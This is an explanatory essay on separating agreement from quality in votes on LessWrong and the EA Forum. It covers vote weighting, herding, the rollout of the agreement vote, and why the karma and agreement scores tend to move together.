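# Separating agreement from quality in votes and ratings on research discussion platforms

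## What a vote on a comment measures, and what the site does with it

Websites where people discuss research usually let readers score one another's contributions, most often by clicking an up or down arrow beside a post or comment. The site adds up the votes, and the total helps decide what later readers see first. Most forums use "karma" to mean the total that a post, comment or user receives from these general votes. LessWrong, a forum about reasoning that now hosts a lot of discussion of artificial intelligence, started from a copy of Reddit's code and kept Reddit's karma system when its developers rebuilt the site in 2017. The EA Forum, where people in the effective altruism movement debate how to do the most good, uses the same voting system as LessWrong.

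A reader who votes on a comment may be judging whether it is good or whether she agrees with it. The two judgments often match, but she may find a careful argument well worth her time while rejecting its conclusion, or agree with every word of a sloppy comment that adds nothing. With only one pair of voting arrows, she has to choose one judgment or combine the two, and nobody can tell from the total which she did.

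### Two comments with the same score

Suppose 100 readers see two comments, and 70 of them hold the majority view on the topic. Comment A disagrees with that view, and 80 readers think it is well made. Comment B states the majority view, and 40 readers think it is well made. Each reader votes +1 on a comment if she agrees with it and thinks it is well made, 0 if only one of these is true, and −1 if neither is.

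Her vote then equals one point for agreeing plus one point for thinking the comment well made, minus one. Added up over everybody, A scores 30 + 80 − 100 = +10 and B scores 70 + 40 − 100 = +10. Now give each reader two votes, one on quality and one on agreement, each of them +1 or −1:

| | Agree | Think it well made | Single vote | Quality vote | Agreement vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comment A (dissents) | 30 | 80 | +10 | +60 | −40 |
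| Comment B (majority view) | 70 | 40 | +10 | −20 | +40 |

The single score is always half the sum of the two separate ones. A site that collects both can therefore work out the single score, but the two can't be recovered from the single score alone, because +10 fits every pair of scores that adds up to +20. Real voters are also less consistent than the ones in this example. A's single score would be +60 if everyone ignored agreement, and −40 if everyone voted on agreement alone. An actual total comes from some unknown mixture of such habits.

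Two-axis voting, which LessWrong has offered on comments since 2022, lets readers cast the two votes separately. It helps only to the extent that readers keep the two judgements separate. The halo effect is the tendency for a judgement on one question to influence the judgement on another. For example, a reader who dislikes a conclusion finds flaws in the argument for it, but overlooks similar flaws when she likes the conclusion.

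The example gives a rough idea of how much of this a site can tolerate. Suppose a quarter of the readers whose two judgements conflict let agreement decide their quality vote as well. A's quality score falls from +60 to +35, and B's rises from −20 to −5. If half of them do it, both comments score +10, as they did with the single vote. The agreement score would still show readers that most people reject A, but the extra button would not help rank the two comments by quality. If more than half do it, B scores higher than A on quality.

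Votes can also mix quality with things other than agreement. Max Harms (2021), in *Improving on the Karma System*, pointed out that a high score may mean a post is informative, is funny, or tells readers what they already believe, and asked what a reader should do with a post that is informative but badly written. Harms proposed separating quality from gratitude rather than from agreement, with readers rating quality on a five-star scale and pressing a separate plus button to thank the author. A reader's ratings would gain weight when they came close to those of a moderator who had evaluated the same post carefully, so rating would become a kind of bet on the moderator's verdict. Harms expected the scheme to be no better than karma at showing controversy and about as prone to bandwagons.

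### From the click to the next reader

LessWrong asks people to upvote what they want to see more of, but doesn't specify what their reasons should be. The EA Forum is more explicit. Lizka's *Guide to norms on the Forum* advises against strong-upvoting because "I agree and want others to see this opinion first", or strong-downvoting because "I disagree with this opinion". A shorter version posted by Aldred, one of the Forum's moderators, adds that readers can use the agreement vote to express either feeling. Apart from a few prohibitions, such as one on voting from several accounts, the guide only offers suggestions and lets people vote by whatever criteria they prefer. Aldred also acknowledges that the guidelines are buried deep in a long page.

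Vote weight is the number of points that one person's vote adds. According to LessWrong's *Vote strength*, an ordinary click counts for 1 point, or 2 once the voter has 1,000 karma. Holding the button down casts a strong vote, worth 3 points at 100 karma, 6 at 1,000, 10 at 25,000 and 16 at 500,000. These differences are large next to typical scores. If one of the readers who voted −1 on comment A instead had 25,000 karma and cast a strong downvote, A's score would drop from +10 to +1.

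Defenders of weighting usually argue that it protects a site's culture when many newcomers arrive at once, and that people who have written well probably judge well. The second argument depends on what the earlier votes measured. If upvotes partly reward agreement, writers who share the majority's views gain karma faster, and their votes then count for more when someone posts a dissenting comment. Harms's scheme would break this cycle because users would gain weight by rating accurately rather than by posting, but it would give moderators considerable power.

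The site then adds the weighted votes, and votes in opposite directions cancel. Fifty points up and fifty down leave a comment at zero, the same score as a comment nobody cared about. Harms complains that karma therefore treats controversy as equivalent to ambivalence. The total also grows with the size of the audience, so a post on a subject that everyone has opinions about can outscore a better one that few people are equipped to read. Lizka and Ben, then on the team that runs the EA Forum, considered renaming the "Top" sorting to indicate more clearly "what karma actually measures", and moving opinion posts on community matters off the front page by default.

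The total affects an item's visibility in several ways. LessWrong's basic list of posts uses a formula borrowed from Hacker News, a technology news site, in which a post's rank rises with karma and falls with age. Readers scanning that list have little besides karma to choose by, because it shows only the title, karma and author unless they click or hover, according to *LessWrong Feed [new, now in beta]*.

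Karma is no longer the only way for a post to reach LessWrong's front page. *Enriched tab is now the default LW Frontpage experience for logged-in users* describes a list filled half by the old formula and half by a recommendation engine, which learns from what people click on, read to the end and vote on. The engine's first version raised the click rate by 20 to 30 per cent, but the team found that it did so by showing the most clickbait-like posts. Votes didn't correct the problem, because people voted on those posts at least as much. The team eventually made the engine draw half of its suggestions from posts more than a year old. This is a small episode, but it counts against the idea that a vote is a considered judgment of quality that only needs to be separated from agreement.

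*The Featured page* announced an experimental EA Forum homepage. Moderators expected to add about six posts a week by hand, and about two more to qualify through karma. To guard against the moderators' biases and blind spots, nearly all posts above 100 karma would be included, apart from categories such as community posts and announcements. Two users' comments describe a feedback loop in which posts with more votes get more readers, who then add more votes. One objected that popular posts would get even more views and unpopular ones fewer, creating an echo chamber. The other remarked that 100 karma might be harder to reach for posts that didn't start on the default page.

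Low scores also reinforce themselves. By default, LessWrong hides a post at −5 even from its page of all posts, so few people will come across it and vote it back up. A single strong downvote from someone with 1,000 karma takes a post from zero to below −5.

Low karma also limits how much a person may write. *Automatic Rate Limiting on LessWrong* gives the rules for January 2025, under which a user with less than 5 total karma may write three comments a day and two posts a week, and a user at −1 or below may write one comment a day and one post every two weeks. Harsher limits require several different downvoters, so that one angry reader can't silence anybody. The moderator who designed the rules admitted that this protection is weak for prolific users, because they pick up a few downvoters even when most people like what they write, and one strong downvote can then trigger a limit.

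The same moderator denied that LessWrong simply punishes dissent, saying that good contrarian posts usually get heavy upvotes and good posts that share the consensus get plenty. Weak posts usually end up somewhat above zero if they share the consensus and somewhat below if they don't. This is an experienced moderator's impression rather than a count, but if it is right, dissent doesn't hurt the score of a good post, though agreement still determines whether a weak one scores above or below zero. This would most affect newcomers who haven't yet learned the site's standards.

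### Votes that follow earlier votes

The loop described so far works only through who gets to see what, with each reader still judging independently. Herding is a further effect, in which seeing earlier ratings changes the ratings people give. Experiments on a news site have measured it. The layout of a typical comment invites herding, as Alex Turner complained in *LessWrong Shows You Social Signals Before the Comment*, because the reader sees the author's name, then the karma, then the agreement score, and only then the text. Turner mainly proposed hiding both scores for the first hour after someone posts a comment, when a lucky strong vote can set off a cascade, and moving the author's name and the scores below the text.

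Oliver Habryka, one of the developers who rebuilt LessWrong, replied that this would take away what readers most need. He reads perhaps a tenth of what he scrolls past, and whether a comment has +2 or +35 karma makes a large difference to whether he starts reading it. Turner had already suggested a compromise, leaving karma at the top and moving agreement to the bottom. That seems sensible, since readers need some guide to what is worth opening but don't need to know beforehand whether other people were persuaded. A member of the LessWrong team objected even to this, because showing the two scores side by side teaches users that the site treats approval and agreement as different things.

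Some people, though, vote against the running total rather than with it. *Do you vote based on what you think total karma should be* describes strong-downvoting a post that the same voter would have weakly upvoted at a lower score. This kind of voting counteracts herding by pulling totals back towards the middle. One participant in the discussion of Turner's post uses strong upvotes to raise items that seem to have sunk by accident, and often withdraws them once other people have voted. Another looks harder for flaws in a comment when its karma is high. These habits may well do some good, but each vote then depends on the running total as well as the comment, so an outsider can't read it as an independent opinion of either quality or truth.

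### Why AI safety forums feel this more

AI safety, the field that tries to prevent advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, is a hard case for any voting or rating system. Experts disagree about basic matters, including how likely a catastrophe is, and many of their claims are about AI systems that nobody has built yet, so the outcomes that could settle an argument come late. Much of the discussion takes place on LessWrong, the EA Forum, and the AI Alignment Forum, which all use karma. The Alignment Forum is for researchers, and its posts also appear automatically on LessWrong. Readers who can't check a technical argument have little to judge it by except its style and conclusion. In the discussion under *Automatic Rate Limiting on LessWrong*, a user whom the site had restricted complained that correct but unfamiliar facts attract disagreement votes, and that downvotes then follow.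 The moderator called this a "legitimately tricky problem" with no simple fix, because confused people also make technical-looking points, and too many such people drive serious researchers away. The EA Forum's staff say that conversations there could shift where funding and talent go.

Three outcomes matter in judging a voting design for such places. The most direct is visibility, meaning which contributions readers see and whether these include well-argued minority views. The second is herding, which affects how informative a score is, since fifty votes that copy the first five hold little more information than the five. The third, the quality of debate, is the hardest to measure. It covers whether people give better arguments, find errors and change their minds, and who writes at all. Harms relays an argument from the video-maker Vihart that voting can affect debate even where readers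 vote purely on quality. Someone who skims can vote on many times more comments than someone who weighs each one, and so has many times the influence on which comments rise. Writers who notice this learn to keep their comments short and agreeable.

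## LessWrong: a second vote for agreement

People asked LessWrong for a separate agreement vote for years before they got one. A commenter on *Positivist's guide to voting*, writing when the site still ran on Python code, called the split a "brilliant suggestion" but gave it low priority unless an experienced programmer volunteered a good deal of time. The discussion *agreement button* was about a smaller change, an optional third button that would let people publicly agree with an author while ordinary votes stayed anonymous. One supporter hoped it would replace the many comments that say little more than "I agree".

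After the site's rebuild, a member of the LessWrong team said he often felt torn between upvoting a comment to encourage its author and downvoting it because its argument had an important flaw that might mislead readers. He thought this conflict favoured arguments for what people already believed. He sketched a system with two votes, only one of which would count towards karma and sorting. He didn't expect it to happen, because he reckoned about 90 per cent of feature ideas aren't worth the added complexity.

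### Two trials and a rollout

The first trial took place at the end of 2021, in the comments on the post "Occupational Infohazards". Readers could use the "overall" vote to show whether they thought a comment contributed to the conversation and wanted more like it, and the "agreement" vote to show whether they agreed with its position. Only the overall vote affected karma and the order of comments.

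The post discussed psychosis and suicides among named people, and one reader thought it a poor place to test software. The team replied that they had asked the author first, and that the single vote seemed to work worst in painful, contested threads. Readers used the two votes differently from the start. One cast many more agreement votes than overall votes, because many comments were right but merely "OK". Another was slower to agree than to upvote, because much of the thread concerned conversations that outsiders hadn't heard. Somebody posted "Yudkowsky is so awesome!!", praising LessWrong's founder, to test whether a comment could get both agreement votes and downvotes, and it did.

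The second trial, held in *Open Thread* (jimrandomh, 2022), a general discussion thread for January, was much more elaborate. It gave readers an overall vote, four further scales and four emoji. The scales ran from true to false, clear to muddled, "hits the mark" to "misses the point", and seeking truth to seeking conflict. The emoji stood for scepticism, enthusiasm, surprise and empathy. jimrandomh called the ballot a "culture-shaping tool" because anyone who opened it, even without voting, would see what the team thought made a comment good or bad.

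In the thread's highest-scoring comment, Zach Stein-Perlman said he was closest to hating the system, at least for general use, because it slowed down voting and reading and gave him little information he couldn't get from reading the comment. Another user, MondSemmel, thought the scales were too closely related to deserve separate votes and expected a finished version to have two or three at most. A member of the team who received several heart emoji couldn't tell whether people sympathized with him or loved what he had written.

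A user called __nobody argued for keeping the detail, because newcomers seldom get a reply explaining what they did wrong and extra scores could teach them something regulars already know. That comment reached +20 overall, with −6 for hitting the mark and −9 for seeking truth. A single strong vote from someone with 10,000 karma is worth 9 points, so with so few votes spread over so many scales, one person could easily produce what looked like the group's opinion.

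LessWrong then returned to two votes. The team tried them on more than fifteen threads, and on 24 June 2022 turned them on for all new comment threads.

### What the two votes do

Readers use the karma vote, on the left, to show roughly whether they want to see more or less of this kind of comment. They use the agreement vote, on the right, to show whether they agree with what the comment says. They can cast either vote without the other. Both votes can be normal or strong, so each has five settings: strongly up, up, blank, down and strongly down.

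Agreement votes have the same weights as karma votes, but they don't change the author's karma or the comment's position. On the EA Forum's scale, which is part of the software it shares with LessWrong, a strong vote is worth 1 point from a completely new user and 10 points from a user with 25,000 karma. During the launch discussion, a comment reached −10 on agreement after one vote, which a reader called "utterly unintuitive".

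The reader had a point. If karma shows anything useful about a voter, it is probably a sense of what suits the site, which is some reason to weight votes on quality but much less reason to weight votes on whether a claim is right. Someone who earned 25,000 karma by writing about productivity may know little about neural networks, yet one strong disagreement from that person cancels the agreement of ten new users who build them. Some readers like to compare the two scores directly, and equal weights might make that harder, but both scores are sums of points, and neither shows how many people hold a view.

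A comment starts with its author's own upvote but no agreement vote. Authors can still vote to agree with their own comments. One user proposed disabling this, arguing that strong agreement with oneself adds nothing, while a strong upvote on one's own comment at least shows others that the author thinks it is important.

LessWrong added agreement votes only to comments, and posts kept the single karma vote. A user immediately asked why, and karma is still the only score shown in the site's basic list of posts. Short informal pieces also get agreement votes, because the site's "shortform" feature treats each one as a comment. The biggest change to the system since the launch has been named reactions, which LessWrong began testing in May 2023. Users then debated whether they still wanted agreement votes as well, and the site kept both.

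*Add Agree/Disagree Voting*, a user's proposal to bring the feature to The Motte, a debate forum that had just left Reddit, quotes several personal reasons given by the developer who announced the rollout on LessWrong. He felt freer to upvote a good comment that he wasn't sure was true, because nobody would mistake his vote for a claim that it was. He could also support one side of an argument without giving its author status for repeating a common position at length. He gave the example of AI, where many people have incompatible but valuable ideas about how artificial general intelligence (AI with roughly the full range of human abilities) will develop. He wanted all of them to earn karma for excellent work without the site appearing to endorse each theory.

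Downvotes would also become clearer. Before the split, he had hesitated to downvote someone for belittling others or not reading properly, because people who shared that person's opinion might think they would be downvoted next. He also reported that some comments readers would once have "downvoted to hell" now had positive karma and very low agreement. He didn't link to any, to avoid singling people out, and nobody outside the team could count them from his description. Still, comments with positive karma stay visible, so even a modest number of such comments would mean that readers were seeing dissent they would otherwise have missed.

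*How ForumMagnum builds communities of inquiry*, an essay on the software behind LessWrong and the EA Forum, compares the agreement button to zoning. Planners who can't abolish a polluting industry give it its own district, and the agreement button similarly gives people who badly want to show which side they are on a way to do so without affecting rankings. The comparison only works if those people then stop using the karma button to take sides. As one sceptic pointed out at launch, people who upvote opinions to spread them have no reason to stop, because agreement votes won't spread them.

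### One click or two

The most detailed alternative was a single button shaped like a compass. Its vertical axis ran from good to bad and its horizontal axis from true to false. A reader would click one of four options, such as "good but false", and hold the button down for a strong vote. The user who designed it expected people to neglect a second button and use the first one for everything. Other people disliked having to move the mouse and click twice.

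Two separate votes with five settings each allow 25 combinations, while the compass allows only nine: no vote, or one of four options at one of two strengths. In eight of the 16 missing combinations, the reader votes on only one question. The other eight combine a strong vote on one question with a normal vote on the other.

Losing the mixed strengths would probably do little harm, but losing the blanks would matter a lot on a forum about research. A defender of two buttons gave the example of a specialist who explains something in a field the reader doesn't know. The reader is grateful but isn't qualified to judge whether the explanation is correct. With the compass, she would have to either declare it true or withhold her thanks. The compass would also force anyone who only wanted to mark a statement as false to reward or punish its author. One participant feared that this would bring even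 more karma to people who state popular beliefs.

A further suggestion was to draw a second diamond around the first and make both the corners and the regions between them clickable, which could fit all 25 combinations into one click. The person who suggested it admitted that it would be hard to explain. Another user predicted that people wouldn't neglect the second button but would use it "a ton, reliably, forever". The compass's real advantage is speed, which seems too small a benefit to justify making people vote on claims they can't assess.

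### "Agree" or "true"

The compass's designer had a more fundamental objection to the word "agree". He had hoped for a vote that would train people to separate whether a claim is true from how much they want to promote it. He thought "agree" invited them to express group loyalty instead. A commenter would then take a low agreement score as a sign that he was unlike everybody else, and the score would stay on his comment permanently.

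People had already argued about this under jimrandomh's thread, where the buttons were labeled "true" and "false". MikkW found it unpleasant to call someone's sincere account of a feeling false and would rather have voted "disagree". John Maxwell thought "true" was too strong a claim for a voter to make, since the voter has usually thought less about the comment than the person who wrote it. On the other side, hamnox considered agreement irrelevant to quality on a site like LessWrong and wanted a button for checking facts.

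Agreeing with an ordinary factual claim, such as that there are parrots in Brazil, is nearly the same as thinking it true. The two differ when a statement refers to the speaker. If someone writes "I see a parrot", a reader in another city may disagree in the sense that she sees none, while accepting that the writer is telling the truth. One participant therefore proposed defining agreement as "I could also say this truthfully", and the compass's designer was willing to accept something close to that. A member of the team suggested using hover text to ask readers whether the content of the comment was true, and later added a clause to ask whether a reported feeling or belief "resonates" with them.

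The more practical argument against "true" is that most sentences people write are true. If readers followed the instruction literally, nearly every comment would collect truth votes, and each comment's total would mainly show how many people had read it. Agreement at least applies to recommendations, forecasts and matters of taste, on which readers differ.

Other research suggests that the label on a button can change what people use it for. In *Changing the incentive structure of social media platforms to halt the spread of misinformation*, Globig and colleagues built a simulated social media site with "trust" and "distrust" buttons beside "like" and "dislike". More than 900 participants saw up to a hundred news stories, half of them untrue. They used the trust and distrust buttons more than the others to distinguish true stories from false ones, and people who could receive this feedback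 became more likely to repost true stories. This is some evidence against a claim made at LessWrong's launch, that a site can't control what its votes mean and will only measure "boo" and "yay". It helps less in choosing between "agree" and "true", because the label that worked was "trust", and because the experimenters could check the stories against known facts, which nobody can yet do for most of the claims in an argument about future AI systems.

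### Which claim the vote refers to

A comment may contain five claims, but a reader gets one agreement vote for all of them. Both words have this problem, and no other label would fix it.

If a comment makes three claims, and 80 per cent of readers accept each one independently of the others, about 51 per cent will accept all three and about 90 per cent will accept at least two. Suppose 100 of these readers cast normal votes, worth one point each. If they vote "agree" only when they accept all three claims, and "disagree" otherwise, the score will be about +2. If they vote "agree" when they accept at least two, it will be about +79. The score therefore depends on how voters interpret the agreement vote as well as on their opinions of the claims, and people reading the score can't tell which interpretation the voters used.

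Some voters will use neither rule and instead respond to the claim they care about most, or to the one obvious mistake. This makes a disagreement score on a long comment very hard to interpret. A score of −15 could mean that the author drew the wrong conclusion, or got one date wrong in an otherwise convincing argument.

The problem also arises in short comments. In the first trial, a user wrote that he guessed he would keep using the first vote as before and use the second only in clear cases. He then asked what it would mean for someone to agree with this. The voter might believe his prediction or might intend to do the same.

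People suggested several fixes. One commenter posted a comment, then added replies that each restated one of its claims, so that readers could vote on each claim separately. This works without new software, but it takes effort and clutters the page. Another idea was to let readers highlight a passage and assign it a probability, and to have the site colour the passage based on those probabilities.

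A third suggestion was to let a post's author name the claim that people should vote on. The objection used the example of Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2022 post listing reasons to expect that advanced AI would kill everyone. If he had chosen the claim that the risk of extinction is at least 50 per cent, many readers might have agreed with it while rejecting much of his detailed argument, and the high agreement score beside the post would have looked like support for all of it. Displaying the chosen claim next to the score would reduce the confusion, but people who only skim the page would still see a famous author, a long list of arguments and a large positive score.

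The same difficulty is a good reason to leave posts without agreement votes. Posts are usually longer than comments and make more claims, so the score would be least informative where most readers would see it. But readers of a critical post want to know whether others found it convincing or only well written, and a rough answer might be better than none. LessWrong has in effect accepted a rough answer for comments. An agreement score works best on a comment that makes one claim, so commenters who want to know what readers believe have some incentive to write that way.

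### What the two numbers hide

LessWrong adds up agreement votes the same way as karma. If each vote is worth a point, ten people agreeing with nobody opposed gives +10, and so does a split of 30 to 20. One user argued that this hardly matters for karma, since a low total means that a comment isn't attracting much support, whether people are divided or don't care. But for agreement, having no opinion on a claim isn't evidence against it, and the user wanted to know how the people with opinions divided.

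GreaterWrong, an alternative website for reading LessWrong, shows the number of people who agree against the number who disagree, such as 10:1, and displays the weighted total only when the reader points at the ratio. The ratio is a better display for agreement than the weighted total because it shows a split directly and prevents one powerful voter from looking like ten people. When few people vote, a ratio such as 2:1 may look like a clear lead, but readers can see from the two counts how small the vote was. LessWrong's own interface also shows the number of votes when readers hover over a score, but not how those votes split.

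Even with better totals, readers couldn't tell which votes came from the same people. The compass's designer described looking at +8 karma and −9 agreement on his own comment and having no idea how to relate them. Perhaps people thought it good but wrong, or perhaps one group had upvoted it and another had disagreed. Suppose ten readers each cast both votes on a comment, and every vote is worth one point:

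| | Upvote, agree | Upvote, disagree | Downvote, agree | Downvote, disagree | Karma | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone separates the two | 0 | 6 | 4 | 0 | +2 | −2 |
| Most vote the same way twice | 4 | 2 | 0 | 4 | +2 | −2 |

In the first row, all six people who reject the comment's claims still value it. In the second, most of the people who reject it also downvote it. The comment's author sees the same pair of scores in both cases and would probably hope for the first. A participant in the launch debate who otherwise liked the system agreed that showing the four groups separately would help. This would take some space on the page, but it would let readers check how often people downvote a comment they disagree with.

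Because of this confusion, seeing the two scores gave the designer a strong feeling that he should never comment on LessWrong again, which he said ordinary downvotes didn't do. Another user was usually happy to see disagreement on a comment that was also popular. This user suspected that they reacted differently because he had mostly felt understood on LessWrong, whereas the designer had often felt attacked and misinterpreted, and had rarely seen anyone defend him. If so, the system may be hardest on people who hold minority views, whom it was supposed to help. Two people's reactions can't show how common this is, and the people it drove away would be the least likely to report it.

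### The effort of voting and the effort of replying

Answering two questions also makes voting harder. Some readers said they now felt obliged to make two judgements about every comment and work out the difference between them. One complained that "I want to see this on LessWrong" and "I agree" didn't feel like separate thoughts, so each vote involved a moment of confusion. Another believed he was already good at not punishing people for disagreeing with him when he voted on a quick overall impression, though he granted that having to analyse that impression was sometimes useful.

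Nobody has to use both buttons, which is the usual reply to the complaint about effort. This answers the complaint but gives up part of the benefit, because a reader who ignores the agreement button and votes as before still casts a karma vote that mixes agreement with quality. That vote counts as much towards the ranking as one that separates them.

An opposite worry was that the new button would make disagreement too easy to express. LessWrong previously gave people who disagreed with a comment no simple way to show it, so they had some reason to write a reply and work out exactly what was wrong. With the button, they might just click instead. *FB/Discord Style Reacts*, an earlier proposal for reactions on LessWrong, contains an answer to this. It accepts that an unexplained downvote is unpleasant, but argues that if a site demands reasons, people "will probably just stop giving feedback".

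An experiment by Wang (2022) supports part of the worry. She gave 368 people a news website with thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, a space for comments, or both, and found that the buttons led to more affective polarisation, meaning greater hostility towards people on the other side. But LessWrong's readers already had up and down buttons before the second vote was added, and a disagreement vote may well be less hostile than the downvote it replaces. Greater polarisation also doesn't show that people write fewer replies. Testing that would require comparing how often readers replied to contested comments before and after June 2022, or in threads with and without the second vote.

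### Whether agreement should affect the ranking

The most serious objection was to the rule that agreement doesn't affect what people see first. The person who raised it said he used to vote by roughly the product of how glad he was that someone had written a comment and how much he agreed with it. He thought this came closer to the purpose of a ranking, because votes guide what other people read and, other things being equal, he would rather send them to something right than to something wrong.

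This is a strong argument. Someone who asks whether a proof contains an error, or which safety test a laboratory ran, wants the correct answer at the top. A wrong answer that is clear, courteous and well organised may deserve credit for effort, but it could waste the time of everyone who reads it first and mislead those who read no further. When readers know the subject, their agreement is often the best available sign of which answer is right. Leaving agreement out of the ranking discards this information in order to be fair to people who are wrong.

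The developer who had announced the feature called it a fair point and replied that threads have different purposes. When a thread explores a topic, he wanted to reward the most surprising new information over what everyone already knew. When it answers a question, he wanted to see the answer. He expected people to upvote correct answers in question threads anyway, and promised to watch for threads where the system failed. Another defender distinguished true comments from "truth-tracking" ones, which help people find out what is true. A page that puts the audience's main beliefs first can become an echo chamber more easily than one that puts good reasoning first, including good reasoning for conclusions most people reject.

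The distinction between kinds of thread seems right, but if readers upvote an answer because they think it is correct, the karma vote again includes agreement and means something different from a karma vote in an open-ended debate. LessWrong doesn't mark which kind of thread a reader is in, and many threads are both. For example, a discussion of whether a training method makes an AI system deceptive may begin with the results of one experiment, which readers can look up, and end with predictions about future systems that nobody can check yet.

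One user proposed a slider that would let each post's author set how much agreement should count. At one end, agree votes would earn commenters no karma, and at the other they would earn a lot. Comparing posts over time could show which settings produced better discussions. A second user liked the idea but wanted the slider to affect only the order of comments, never karma. That version is better because an author who asks a factual question could put the answers with the most agreement first without giving their writers more voting power in later arguments. Others instead asked for a sorting option that would favour comments with high karma and low agreement. They reasoned that people who upvoted a comment despite disagreeing with it must have found something valuable in it, so such comments were a good place to look for unfamiliar arguments.

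The existing rule is probably the safer default for most of what AI safety researchers argue about on LessWrong. Voters can't check the answers to most of the large questions, and on those the agreement score mostly reflects which view is common among people with a lot of karma. The rule works less well for factual questions, but readers can still see the agreement score beside each comment.

How much the rule changes depends on how often the two scores differ. At launch, one user said he would be "extremely surprised" if karma didn't follow agreement in most cases, and offered to bet on it. He expected the two to differ only for excellent arguments that people reject, true but banal remarks, comments used as polls, and posts involving a lot of social conflict. The EA Forum adopted the system about two months later, and a user there who compared the two scores found that they were strongly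 related.

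## The EA Forum: how far the two scores come apart

Within about a day of LessWrong's rollout, a user of the EA Forum asked for agreement votes there too. In the June 2022 discussion of the request, *"Two-factor" voting ("two dimensional": karma, agreement) for EA forum?*, a commenter called Khorton was "tired of being downvoted when I provide useful information" in support of unpopular conclusions. Others doubted that a second vote would help. One thought people were too biased to tell agreement from appreciation, so two scores would only hide the bias better. Another predicted that people would cast both votes the same way more than 95 per cent of the time, so readers would see either the same number twice or a difference they couldn't interpret.

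### A trial without a comparison

JP Addison, a member of the Forum's team, replied that the team would first try the system on posts with many comments. The team invited authors to opt in, but the trial moved very slowly. After seeing the feature work on LessWrong, the team felt it was "wasting a great tool". About two months after LessWrong's rollout, the team turned on agreement votes for all new comment threads. It expected to keep them but promised to evaluate the change in October.

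The feature stayed, but there appears to be no published controlled evaluation of it on the EA Forum or LessWrong. The opt-in trial couldn't have provided one even with more volunteers, because authors who want to see disagreement under their posts probably attract different discussions from authors who don't. A better trial would have randomly assigned each new thread one kind of vote or two. The team could then have compared how often critical comments fell below zero, how many replies they got and whether their writers came back.

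Turning the feature on everywhere left no threads without it for comparison. Comparing the months before and after wouldn't help much either, because the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022. Its founder had been one of the movement's largest donors, and the scandal would have changed how people argued and voted on the Forum under any system.

### Signs that people vote the same way twice

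Later in 2022 a user plotted the karma of the Forum's comments against their agreement scores and found a strong relationship. The user also identified roughly four kinds of outlier: comments very high on both scores, comments very low on both, comments with high karma but strong disagreement, and comments with negative karma but strong agreement. The first two kinds are extreme but fit the overall pattern, so only the last two contain information that a single score would have lost.

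The best-known mismatch between the two scores was on a complaint about the feature. Its author couldn't imagine strongly disagreeing with a comment and still wanting more people to see it. Readers upvoted the complaint but voted to disagree with it, and one pointed out that this was a good example of what the author couldn't imagine. The author enjoyed the irony but still expected to cast both votes the same way in the vast majority of cases.

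The comments with the most agreement all defended someone or something against questions or criticism, mostly the movement's leaders or their decisions. None was about the movement's core work. So the highest agreement scores reflected which side people took in a controversy. That may be worth knowing, but it doesn't show which arguments about charity or AI are sound.

Young (2022), in *What is the most pressing feature to add to the forum?*, asked people to upvote features that the community should want and to use the agreement vote for features they wanted personally. He soon dropped the rule because the two scores were "basically entirely correlated". This is surprising given that he had explained the difference in the post, but people tend to assume that what would help them would help others, and a one-line feature request contains little reasoning to rate separately from the request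 itself.

Some users may not have understood the buttons. In the days after FTX collapsed, one user used a comment to run a small poll on whether voting on the Forum had got worse, and asked people to answer only with the agreement vote. The comment soon had 17 karma votes, with a total score of 3. Its author guessed that many people had used the wrong button, though some may have disliked the poll.

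Years later, the moderators still didn't know how many users were aware of the voting guidelines. Aldred said they worried most about people who vote but seldom write. Someone who posts a bad comment gets downvotes and replies, but someone who votes against the guidelines gets no feedback and can keep doing so indefinitely.

### Why the scores move together

One explanation is a halo effect, with agreement colouring the karma vote. In the earlier example of 100 readers, 80 per cent thought the dissenting comment A well made, and 40 per cent thought so of comment B, which states the majority view. Now suppose that these shares are higher among readers who agree with a comment and lower among those who disagree:

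| | Well made, among those who agree | Well made, among those who disagree | Quality vote without halo | Quality vote with halo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comment A (dissents) | 90% of 30 | 60% of 70 | +60 | +38 |
| Comment B (majority view) | 55% of 70 | 25% of 30 | −20 | −8 |

A now has 69 readers who think it is well made and 31 who don't, which gives +38. B has 46 and 54, which gives −8. The gap between them shrinks from 80 points to 46. A loses more than B gains because most of A's readers disagree with it, and some of them mark it down for that reason. A is still well ahead, which it wouldn't be with a single vote. A halo effect of this size would weaken the second vote but not make it useless.

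The user who suggested the halo effect said the correlation could also come from voters judging comments well. People tend to agree with true claims, and true claims tend to be useful, so comments that attract agreement would also deserve more karma. The user suspected that this explanation fit the Forum better than the halo effect did, but didn't take it for granted.

The flattering account is most plausible for claims that readers can check. If someone misreports what a charity spends per person, readers who notice should disagree and have good reason to downvote too. The account is much less plausible for moral questions or forecasts about AI, where agreement may be weak evidence of who is right.

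A related argument applies even to moral questions. One commenter pointed out that a repugnant conclusion counts against the assumptions behind it, so a reader who is sure the conclusion is wrong can infer that the argument has a flaw. This inference is valid, but it doesn't make the argument a poor contribution. The argument may be the clearest available statement of a problem, and people may learn a good deal from working out which assumption fails. Another user took roughly this view and wanted people to upvote good arguments with uncomfortable conclusions and record their disagreement separately.

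Some people also deliberately base their karma votes on their opinions. The user who complained about agreement votes downvoted comments for promoting bad ideas, and strongly downvoted those that promoted dangerous ones. Better button labels might help with a halo effect, which is a mistake that a voter might want to correct, but they wouldn't change a deliberate policy about what others should read.

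The remaining explanation is the number of readers, which a third participant thought was the biggest cause and which has nothing to do with how any individual votes. It is separate from the first two explanations, although the user who had proposed them replied that it could be broken down into those two. If every voter had a 75 per cent chance of upvoting a comment and a separate 75 per cent chance of agreeing with it, a comment with 20 voters would on average get +10 on both scores, and one with 200 voters would get +100. The scores would be almost perfectly correlated across comments with different audience sizes, even though knowing how someone cast one vote would not help you predict the other.

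A bigger audience raises both scores together only because most votes on both questions are positive. If readers usually upvoted a certain kind of comment but disagreed with it, a bigger audience would widen the gap between its two scores. Audience size therefore explains high scores on both questions better than low scores on both.

Vote weight also adds to the correlation. A user whose strong vote is worth 9 points can move both of a comment's scores by 9 in the same direction, so any link between that user's two judgements has a large effect on the totals.

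### What data would tell these apart

The effect of audience size is the easiest to remove. An analyst could compare the share of voters who upvoted each comment with the share who agreed, instead of comparing totals. If the correlation mostly disappeared, it came from the number of readers. *Popularity and Quality in Social News Aggregators* (2015) applies a more elaborate version of this idea to Reddit and Hacker News, with a statistical model that estimates an article's quality separately from its popularity. The rank correlation between the two was 0.8 on Hacker News and 0.54 in Reddit's world news section, and articles of similar quality could differ greatly in popularity. The method accounts for exposure, but it still estimates quality from votes, so the estimate can include agreement.

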